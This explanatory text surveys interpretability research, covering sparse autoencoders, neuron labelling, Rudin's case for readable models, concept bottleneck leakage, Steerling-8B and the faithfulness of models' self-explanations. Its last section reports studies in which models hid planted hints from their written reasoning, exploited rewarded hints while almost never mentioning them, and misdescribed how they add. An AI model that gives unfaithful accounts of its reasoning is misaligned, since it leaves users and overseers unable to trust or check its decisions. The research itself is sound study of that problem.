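The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping directions. Two neurons can hold three concepts if the directions are (1, 0), (−½, 0.87) and (−½, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To read a concept, a later neuron multiplies each activation by the matching number in that concept's direction, adds the products, and replaces a negative sum with zero. If only the first concept is present, its reading is 1, and the sums for the other two are −½, so their readings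 are zero. The arrangement relies on concepts rarely occurring together, because when two are present, their readings fall to ½, and when all three are, the directions cancel and every reading is zero.

Superposition occurs in small networks designed to require it. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account of the research, describes one that Anthropic trained to represent 400 features with 30 neurons. But a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. If two neurons represent two concepts in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both concepts, although there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

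A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions by rewriting the activations h in two steps:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one learned unit, and the matching column of W₂ is the direction that the unit adds to the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activity, so most units stay at zero on any one input. A common variant called TopK drops the second term and keeps only a fixed number of the most active units. There are usually many more learned units than entries in h, often 32 times as many.

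This formula does not take into account what the model does with the activations. In the example with three directions, suppose the first two concepts are present, so the activations are (½, 0.87). The intended solution activates two units at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single unit that points along (½, 0.87) gives the same reconstruction for a penalty of λ. If the two concepts often occur together, training may produce the single unit instead, and an investigator would then find one concept where the model has two.

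A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of a model's activations also loses information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with the reconstruction usually made a language model predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

### Automatic labels

A sparse autoencoder supplies tens of thousands of units without descriptions, so researchers have language models write the labels. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a standard procedure:

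1. Collect up to 15 passages on which the unit is most active.
2. Ask a language model, here GPT-4o-mini, for a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give the description to a second copy of the language model, along with 50 passages that activate the unit and 50 random ones that don't, and ask it to say which are which.
4. Use its accuracy as the label's score. Guessing gives 0.5.

Overly broad labels can easily inflate this score. If a unit responds only to the word "plaintiff", the label "legal text" will still score almost perfectly, because few of the 50 random passages are about law. Legal passages without that word would expose the error, but a random sample contains hardly any. The procedure also tests only when the unit is active, not what it contributes to the output.

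### Different seeds and random directions

If sparse autoencoders uncover the concepts a model uses, training one again with a different random seed should give much the same units. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired the units of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a pair as shared if the directions that activate the two units had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the directions the units add did too. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Two autoencoders trained on a small model, Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their units. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 units each, shared only 30%.

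Many of the unshared units had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865, but the unit paired with it in the other autoencoder was almost unrelated to it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a sparse autoencoder provides a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offered a defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a unit reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They then compared stable units, which reappeared in at least 95% of runs, with unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable units badly damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Removing four times as many unstable units, to compensate for their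 being active less often, did little damage. The unstable units also tended to have more superficial labels. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their labels, compared with 11.3% for the stable units.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable units of different runs lie in much the same region of activation space. The runs seem to divide that region differently, much as the same two numbers can be given directly or as their average and difference. This supports the method as a whole, but someone whose explanation depends on one particular unit would still have to train several autoencoders to find out whether that unit is stable. Results for larger models may also be worse than those from GPT-2, since Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap shrinks as autoencoders get bigger.

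Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests can detect that an autoencoder has learned the wrong units. They first made artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200, so they knew which directions the autoencoders should find. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the directions; one found only 3. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the others found 7–9%, mostly the common ones.

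They then compared normal autoencoders with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. The scores, from layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B, were nearly equal:

| Test | Normal training | Near-random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a named concept with one unit | 0.72 | 0.69 |
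| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison is a weaker criticism than it looks, because the directions were not very close to random. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which still let it reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any direction it was trained towards, whereas two random directions in a space this large typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the share of variation reconstructed fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. Freezing the weights that determine when each unit is active left only about 30% of units with a label score above 0.7.

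Even so, completely frozen directions did as well as trained ones at finding named concepts in some settings. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that some of the tens of thousands of units will match a concept by chance. They describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders, and propose that new designs should have to clearly beat the random versions.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. The autoencoder's units got label scores similar to those for a trained model, probably because a random network still passes on information about which words it received. A unit can therefore respond reliably to words about time even though the network has learned nothing about time. The label is then accurate, but it describes a pattern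 in the text rather than a computation the network learned.

### The dispute over neurons

Sparse autoencoders seemed necessary because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated how interpretable the neurons of a small language model were, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. That same year, researchers on an OpenAI project could explain only about 1.7% of the neurons they examined. In October 2026, Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers in the field had misread the evidence.

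A neuron's activation in a modern language model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts the two signs, or poles, separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single job.

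Researchers disagree about why one neuron responds to several things. Under superposition, a network represents unrelated concepts with the same neuron because they don't interfere with each other. Cammarata thinks neurons mostly start with one concept and extend to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its triggers were unrelated.

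Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image network that supplied much of the early evidence for superposition, with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. The share of interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. Neurons in smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than arbitrary mixtures. AlexNet's architecture could also explain why *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found neurons a worse basis than combinations of neurons in that early image network, though nobody has shown that the same improvements would work there.

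The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more systematic measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. When Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the selected experts (320 out of 4,096 in each layer) and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier components drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others.

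AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions. Given the descriptions, a second model was 95% accurate at telling passages that activate a neuron from random text. This test has the same weakness as the "plaintiff" example. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, which undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The second model could also use the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text. The last two results are better evidence, since a vague description would be unlikely to produce either.

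Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. A neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the vector at the current token. To describe that fixed vector in words, they used the J-lens, which estimates how a small change at one layer affects the tokens the model is disposed to write, averaged over many positions in many texts. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

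One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, and the neuron's existing automatic label doesn't mention John. Counting the two contributions as the same is sensible when the aim is to explain outputs, but it also makes a favourable result more likely, because a neuron always adds the same vector, varying only in strength and sign, whatever activates it. The J-lens is imperfect too. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some positions corrupts its average, and they developed a version that discards much of this noise.

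A reply came on 28 November 2026 from a group writing as inneratom-ai, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Tigges and colleagues had taken their sparsity figures from a single model. The reply covers 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It fixes the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measures how many neurons each model has to keep for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose about twentyfold. The number also rose in the other three families of ordinary, non-expert models:

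| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The 7.8% figure also excludes a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. With its neurons included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If one ranks all the neurons together instead, 12% are enough.

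These numbers are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. But a complete account of one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would have 286,000 entries, too many for anyone to read even if each had a perfect label. Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 neurons, which are much smaller because they only have to explain a choice between two forms of a verb.

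All these results also depend on the texts used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on gibberish, on patterns a model must learn from the prompt, and on prompts written to defeat its safety training. A label that works on ordinary web pages may fail on these inputs, which are often the ones people most want explained.

### Concepts without names

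Many of these methods produce descriptions in words, so they are poorly suited to finding concepts that people have no word for. The J-lens is an extreme case, because it expresses everything as tokens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, where they argue that the representations a model can report are a small, privileged set on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. Much of that processing may have no short description, although what is hard for the model to report isn't necessarily hard for people to describe.

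Models use some groupings that have no name. No English word covers "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself", but the way the neuron for them developed explains why they are grouped. The neuron for cat faces and car fronts is harder to judge, because it could be described as representing two concepts or a single concept that people don't have. The best evidence would come from the later layers. If they treat cat faces and car fronts alike, the grouping is part of how the model works, but if they use other neurons to separate the two, it is better to describe two concepts that share a neuron.

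If a tool can't find a label for part of a model, that is weak evidence that the part represents an unfamiliar concept, because the tool may be at fault. One of Cammarata's tools indicated that a neuron for the *Titanic* also had unrelated functions. In many of the seemingly unrelated cases, the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

A concept can lack a one-word name. TCAV defines concepts by examples, so an investigator could collect inputs that strongly activate an unfamiliar unit, learn to recognise what they share, and invent a term for it. If other people can then use the term to predict when the unit will be active and what it will do, the term expresses a human concept that describes the unit's computation. If the only accurate description is a list of every input and its activation, nobody has found a concept, although the model may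 still be computing something definite.

Familiar labels can also leave out a lot. The *Titanic* neuron is weakly active on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. Suppose its activation is 10 on passages about the *Titanic* and 1 on passages about other ships, which are 50 times as common. Its total activation is then five times as great on passages that the label doesn't cover. In the experiment by Tigges and colleagues, removing most weak activations raised the loss by only 2.9%, which suggests that they usually matter little. But that increase is an average, and if every token started with the same loss, the loss could have stayed the same on 99% of tokens and almost quadrupled on the remaining 1%.

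## Models built to be explained

Researchers use probes, sparse autoencoders and neuron labels to look for readable parts in models that weren't designed to have them. The alternative is to design a model so that people can read it, or at least its final step. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that such models should usually replace post-hoc explanation for serious decisions.

### Rudin's argument

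The argument that Rudin (2018) makes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, and has developed since, has four steps:

1. A post-hoc explanation of an opaque model is not the calculation that the model performs, so it can be wrong.
2. For most high-stakes problems, many models predict about equally well, and some of them are simple enough to read.
3. When mistakes can do serious harm, people need to be able to check the actual calculation.
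4. Developers should therefore look for an accurate simple model, and use an opaque one only if they can't find one.

Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, making the original unnecessary. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS scores, found that the formula depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

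This objection is strong against stand-ins that imitate a whole model, but weaker against narrow claims, which can be incomplete without being wrong. For example, "With one late payment, the bank would have approved the loan" leaves out almost everything about the bank's model, but running the model once can show that the claim is exactly true.

The claim that a simple model usually exists relies on the Rashomon effect, the existence of many equally good models. Rudin told Scallan (2026), in the interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, that when there are many good models, some of them are often simpler. A large number of models does not by itself imply this. A network with 100 neurons in a layer has more than 10¹⁵⁷ equally accurate versions that differ only in the order of those neurons, and none is simpler than the others. Rudin gives a better reason, which is that data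 is often noisy. If repayment depends partly on luck, such as whether the borrower falls ill, it may be impossible to tell from the data whether a complicated rule is better than a simple one. She and her collaborators have proved that, under general conditions, simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data is noisy.

Her examples support this for data in tables. Three if-then rules that an algorithm learned from data predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, using only age and the number of past crimes. On a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came when engineers read the simple models and noticed mistakes in the data.

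Readable models also make it easier to spot data-entry errors and to see which factors a model leaves out. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider that separately, but Rudin suspects that many don't know they need to.

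Rudin's conclusion would be hard to accept if an opaque model were much more accurate than any readable one. Refusing to use a model that caught many more cancers, for example, would also harm people. Rudin says she has not seen such a case in healthcare, criminal justice, energy or finance, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model.

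The Rashomon effect also causes a problem for Rudin's approach. When several simple models are equally accurate, as in the bank data where a steady job and a guarantor always go together, the reason an applicant receives depends on which model the developer happened to choose. Rudin recommends studying the whole set of good models to see which features matter in all of them.

### Scorecards and additive models

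A scorecard is a formula that people can add up by hand. Rounding the toy lending formula gives this one:

- Start with 1 point.
- Add 1 point for every 10,000 of income.
- Subtract 2 points for each late payment.
- Approve the loan if the total is at least 1.

The applicant who earns 40,000 and has paid late three times gets 1 + 4 − 6 = −1 points, so the bank refuses the loan. With one late payment, the total would be 3. The rounding changes a few close decisions. For example, someone who earns 120,000 and has paid late six times gets 1 point and is approved, although their chance of repayment under the original formula is just below one half.

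This scorecard counts every late payment equally. A generalised additive model drops that restriction and gives each feature its own curve:

logit = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The third late payment can then count against an applicant more than the first. Each curve depends on one feature, so an engineer can draw it as a graph, and the graphs together are the whole model. But no sum of this kind can represent model A, which approves only applicants with both a job and a guarantor. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, noted that additive models are significantly less accurate than models that allow such interactions. They proposed adding a few two-feature terms, which people can read as heat maps. Their training procedure fits the single-feature curves first, then adds the pairs that best explain the remaining errors.

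Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, applied this method to data on 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom died. The data came from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients hospitals could safely treat at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a separate, readable system revealed the misleading pattern that Lipton cites. Asthma seemed to lower the risk of death because patients with asthma had gone straight to intensive care.

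The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it. They rejected the networks anyway, because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received special care and so looked safe to send home. Testing the networks on patients kept out of training would not have revealed the danger, because those patients had received the same care. This is probably the best argument for readable models, since it applies even when an opaque model does better on every available test.

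In the newer additive model, the pattern appears on the graph for asthma. An expert can delete that term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. On the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. Another graph showed a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, because normal or unmeasured rates were recorded as zero.

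The table compares models by AUC. For pneumonia, this is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random forests and boosting combine many small models into one that is hard to interpret.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
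| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosting (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The interpretable model lost almost no accuracy here. But on another of the project's datasets, the old neural networks had scored 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. The simple models available at a given time can therefore involve a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which may shrink when someone invents a more accurate interpretable model.

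Even with a readable model, users need to know the subject. Caruana (2022) points out in a talk that the unedited pneumonia model is right for a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the care that patients normally get, but wrong for deciding who gets that care. The graph for asthma is the same in both cases, and only someone with medical knowledge can tell when to change it.

### Images and language

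An additive model works only if each feature means something by itself. The brightness of one pixel doesn't mean anything by itself, because moving a dog slightly to the left changes most of the pixels without changing what the picture shows. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but she thinks developers can build some kinds of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy.

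The argument from noise is also weaker here. People rarely disagree about whether a clear photograph shows a dog. The next word of a text is much less certain, but language models train on trillions of tokens, enough to pick up patterns too faint to learn from a hospital's records.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that Rudin wrote when developers could still choose between readable and opaque models, but that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. Leonelli proposes using a language model only to extract facts from documents, such as a benefit claimant's income and employment. Experts would set out the relevant variables and how they depend on each other in a Bayesian network, which would then reason from the extracted facts. A claimant could challenge a particular step in that reasoning. But Leonelli concedes that translating text into the network's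 variables is an unsolved problem, and that an error there would lead to a decision based on incorrect facts, even if the reasoning was clear.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, learns two parts together. The first turns the input x into values for named concepts, c = φ(x), and the second, often a weighted sum, computes the output from those values, y = ψ(c). Developers need training examples labeled with both the concepts and the outcome.

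Suppose a bank's model reads letters from applicants and computes values for "steady job" and "late payments", and its logit is 2 × job − 3 × late. For values of 0.9 and 0.2, the logit is 1.2. People can correct these values, which is one of the main attractions of the design. A loan officer who knows that an applicant's job has just ended can set the job value to zero, and the logit falls to −0.6.

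The danger is leakage, which occurs when a concept's value carries information that its label doesn't. Suppose "steady job" is the only concept, but the right decision is to approve people who have both a job and a guarantor. Training may then produce these values:

| Applicant | True label for "steady job" | Model's value | Decision (approve above 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and guarantor | 1 | 0.9 | Approve |
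| Job only | 1 | 0.8 | Refuse |
| No job | 0 | 0.1 | Refuse |

Every value rounds to the correct label, and every decision is correct. But the explanation "refused because of the value for steady job" is misleading, since the second applicant has a job but no guarantor. If an officer confirms the job by setting the value to 1, the bank approves the loan, although the model had already detected the job.

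*CBM-Bench* (2026), a guide to evaluating these models, measures leakage for each concept as

leakage = max(0, [I(c, y) − I(c*, y)] / H(y))

Here c is the model's value, c* is the true label, H(y) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and I is how much of that uncertainty a value removes. If half of applicants have a job and half have a guarantor, independently, the true job label removes 38% of the uncertainty and the model's value removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62.

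*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't reduce accuracy. The paper proposes predicting the outcome from the concepts that should be least relevant, and checking whether the model's values for those concepts predict it better than the true labels do. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images, so a model that still predicts the outcome well must be getting its information some other way. One popular design that needs no human concept labels leaked strongly.

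A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found average leakage of 0.05 for a standard concept bottleneck, 0.10 and 0.11 for two designs that are more flexible, and 0.002 for a fourth. The fourth scored so low because it predicts the outcome from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concepts may not explain the outcome at all.

An obvious remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before computing the output. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc way of imposing a real bottleneck. In the bank example, rounding removes the leak but lowers the best possible accuracy from 100% to 75%, because the model can no longer distinguish the first two applicants. Adding "guarantor" to the list of concepts is a better remedy, but for complex tasks nobody can list everything that matters. Some designs therefore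 add unlabelled values that bypass the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing this bypass can substantially reduce accuracy, but also treats the bypass as a direct route for leakage.

### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs model, applies the idea to a language model with eight billion parameters. The first task was to make a list of concepts, and Madsen and colleagues did this in three steps:

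1. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, which produced about 14 million different tags.
2. A program grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. A language model named the rest, and the team merged near-duplicates, leaving 33,732 concepts.
3. A smaller model learned to recognise these concepts and labelled passages containing about 1.5 trillion tokens.

Most of Steerling is an ordinary transformer, which computes a vector h for each token. A concept layer then splits h into three parts:

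h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Each named concept has a learned direction Kᵢ and an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1. The second sum covers 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model learned without labels. The residual ε is whatever is left. The last layer is linear, so the logit for any token is exactly the sum of these parts' contributions. In the final model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at once. In an invented example, a logit of 5.0 for "goal" is the sum of 2.1 from "football", 0.4 from "sports broadcasting", 1.5 from unnamed concepts and 1.0 from the residual.

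The sum is exact by construction, but this guarantees less than it seems to. The residual is defined as the difference between h and the concepts, so the sum would be just as exact if the concepts were meaningless. The error terms in attribution graphs have the same effect. Madsen and colleagues therefore measure the concepts' share of the total:

share = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

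The share averages 0.89 after instruction tuning, but it doesn't measure how much of an output the named concepts explain, because it also counts the unnamed concepts and ignores cancellation. For example, if the named concepts contribute +3, the unnamed ones −3 and the residual +0.5, the share is 0.92, although the logit equals the residual alone.

Leaving out the residual, the unexplained part, would force the share to 100%. Madsen and colleagues tried this on a smaller model, and its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell from about 36% to 31%.

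### What lies below the concept layer

The concept layer shows that "football" raised the logit for "goal" but not why "football" was active. Its activation depends on 32 transformer layers, which are as opaque as those of other language models. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

The researchers tried to make a late version of the model write about chosen concepts by adding the concepts' directions to its earlier layers. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the addition, because the model's training had included nothing like it. Further training with such additions improved the results. The exact sum predicts the effect of changing a concept's contribution at the last step while holding everything else fixed, but it doesn't cover changes made earlier in the network or their effects on later tokens.

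Leakage is also possible. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The concept's contribution to the logit would be correct, but its label would be incomplete. To discourage this, they often replaced the model's concept values with the true labels during training. In a small experiment, phasing out the replacement early lowered the match between concepts and their names from about 3.7 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. They track four interpretability measures, but none directly tests for leakage, so the shuffling test or a similar one would be a useful addition.

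Training with masked words gives input scores a firmer basis than they have in most language models, because the model has learned to handle masked words, which makes the mask a valid baseline. The scores may still fail to predict correctly what masking a word will do. They also come from integrated gradients, which here averages gradients over points between the mask and the real word. Madsen and colleagues describe these points as states the model was trained on, but the training inputs contained only masks and real words, not the points between them.

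Steerling can also retrieve similar passages from about 11 billion pieces of training text. Madsen and colleagues say this measures similarity, not influence. The measure depends partly on a separate model, which encoded the passages, and a small network maps Steerling's vectors into that model's vector space. In a test, the search found a passage's own entry among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. Because the queries were already in the index, the test checked the search but not the mapping.

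### Do people recognise the concepts?

Madsen and colleagues tested the list of concepts on people. For each of 100 concepts, they collected words that are unusually common in passages labelled with that concept. Nine people saw only these words, suggested a name for the concept, and rated whether the words formed a recognisable one. They said yes in 55% of responses, were unsure in 27%, and found the words incoherent in 17%.

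Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other participants 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or less. The automatic names therefore fit these groups of words well. But the words came from the training text, so the result does not depend on Steerling.

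The evidence about the model itself is a language model's ratings of how well each concept's name fits the tokens that the concept promotes. The ratings averaged 3.81 out of 5 after instruction tuning. They support the names as descriptions of what the concepts add to the output, but not of when the concepts become active.

### The cost in accuracy

Madsen and colleagues trained small language models with and without the concept layer to see whether interpretability reduces performance more as models grow. They conclude that the layer has a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with computation, and that all four interpretability measures improve as well. One reason to expect the loss of performance to shrink with scale is that the layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in their smallest model but only 4% in Steerling.

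The direct comparison covers a fairly narrow range, because the models without the layer used at most 10²⁰ operations and those with it used at least 10¹⁹. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²², hundreds of times more than any model without the layer. Extrapolating from the small models gave a predicted loss of 2.61 for Steerling, fairly close to the actual loss of 2.72. But measuring the layer's effect on loss at that size would require an otherwise identical model without it.

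Madsen and colleagues instead compare Steerling with other open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times more computation:

| Model | Base version, average of seven tests | Instruction-tuned version, average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
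| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues report that the base version scores about 10% below the others' average. For the instruction-tuned versions, which are closer to what people use, the gap is about 26%. The concept layer may not have caused either gap. Steerling was trained with less computation, its first training run included little mathematics and code, and a poorly chosen masking schedule hurt its general knowledge until later training repaired much of the damage. The other models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The comparison shows that a language model with a concept layer can work reasonably well, but not that it could match the best current models.

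## Explanations that language models give of themselves

Steerling needs a special layer before anyone can read the concepts behind its outputs. With an ordinary chatbot, an easier method is to ask it for an explanation. If a bank's language model refuses a loan, the loan officer can ask why and get a fluent reply within seconds. The reply will almost certainly be plausible, but it may not be faithful to how the model reached its decision.

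### What a model can write about itself

A model can produce at least three kinds of text that people take as explanations:

- Written reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, comes before the answer. The bank's model might write "three late payments, low income, so the risk is high" and then "refuse".
- An explanation after the answer replies to a question such as "Why did you refuse?"
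- A report on internal states describes the model's own activations, for example "I am thinking about late payments".

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is the kind of explanation most likely to be faithful, because the model computes the answer from that reasoning as well as from the input. An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it.

Nothing in ordinary training checks a language model's explanations of itself against the computation they describe. The model first learns to predict human text. If two models give the same probability to the words "because of the late payments", they get the same loss on those words, even if late payments affected only one model's decision. Developers then train the model further with rewards. A reward for correct answers favours any reasoning that leads to them, including reasoning that leaves out important steps. A reward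 for responses that people like favours plausible explanations. Training may still produce faithful explanations, but researchers have to test for them.

### Planted hints

One way to test a model's explanation is to put something in the prompt that is known to affect the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning tasks. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the correct answer to every worked example was "(A)". These biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models justified the wrong answers on other grounds and hardly ever mentioned the bias.

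Later models learned to reason at length before answering, which might have made their reasoning more faithful. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test of two of them, by Chen and colleagues:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
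3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The prompts differed only in the hint, so it must have caused the switches, except for a few that would have happened by chance.

Chen and colleagues then trained Claude further on difficult problems, rewarding only correct answers. It mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six training environments they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

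These tests reveal omissions, but a model that leaves out a hint may still describe the rest of its reasoning correctly. The tests also work only when the model follows the hint. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that stronger models do this less often, leaving fewer cases to examine. They cite Anthropic's admission in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 documentation that it had no workable test designed specifically for faithful reasoning.

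### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

Attribution graphs, which trace intermediate steps inside a model, let researchers compare a model's explanation of its answer with the computation that produced it. The study that traced the route from "Dallas" to "Austin" also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. The graph contained two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

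When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The graph showed no such procedure, although the explanation was partly right because the model did combine the 6 with the 9. The model had learned to add from one set of examples and to describe addition from another, and nothing in its training made its descriptions match the way it added.

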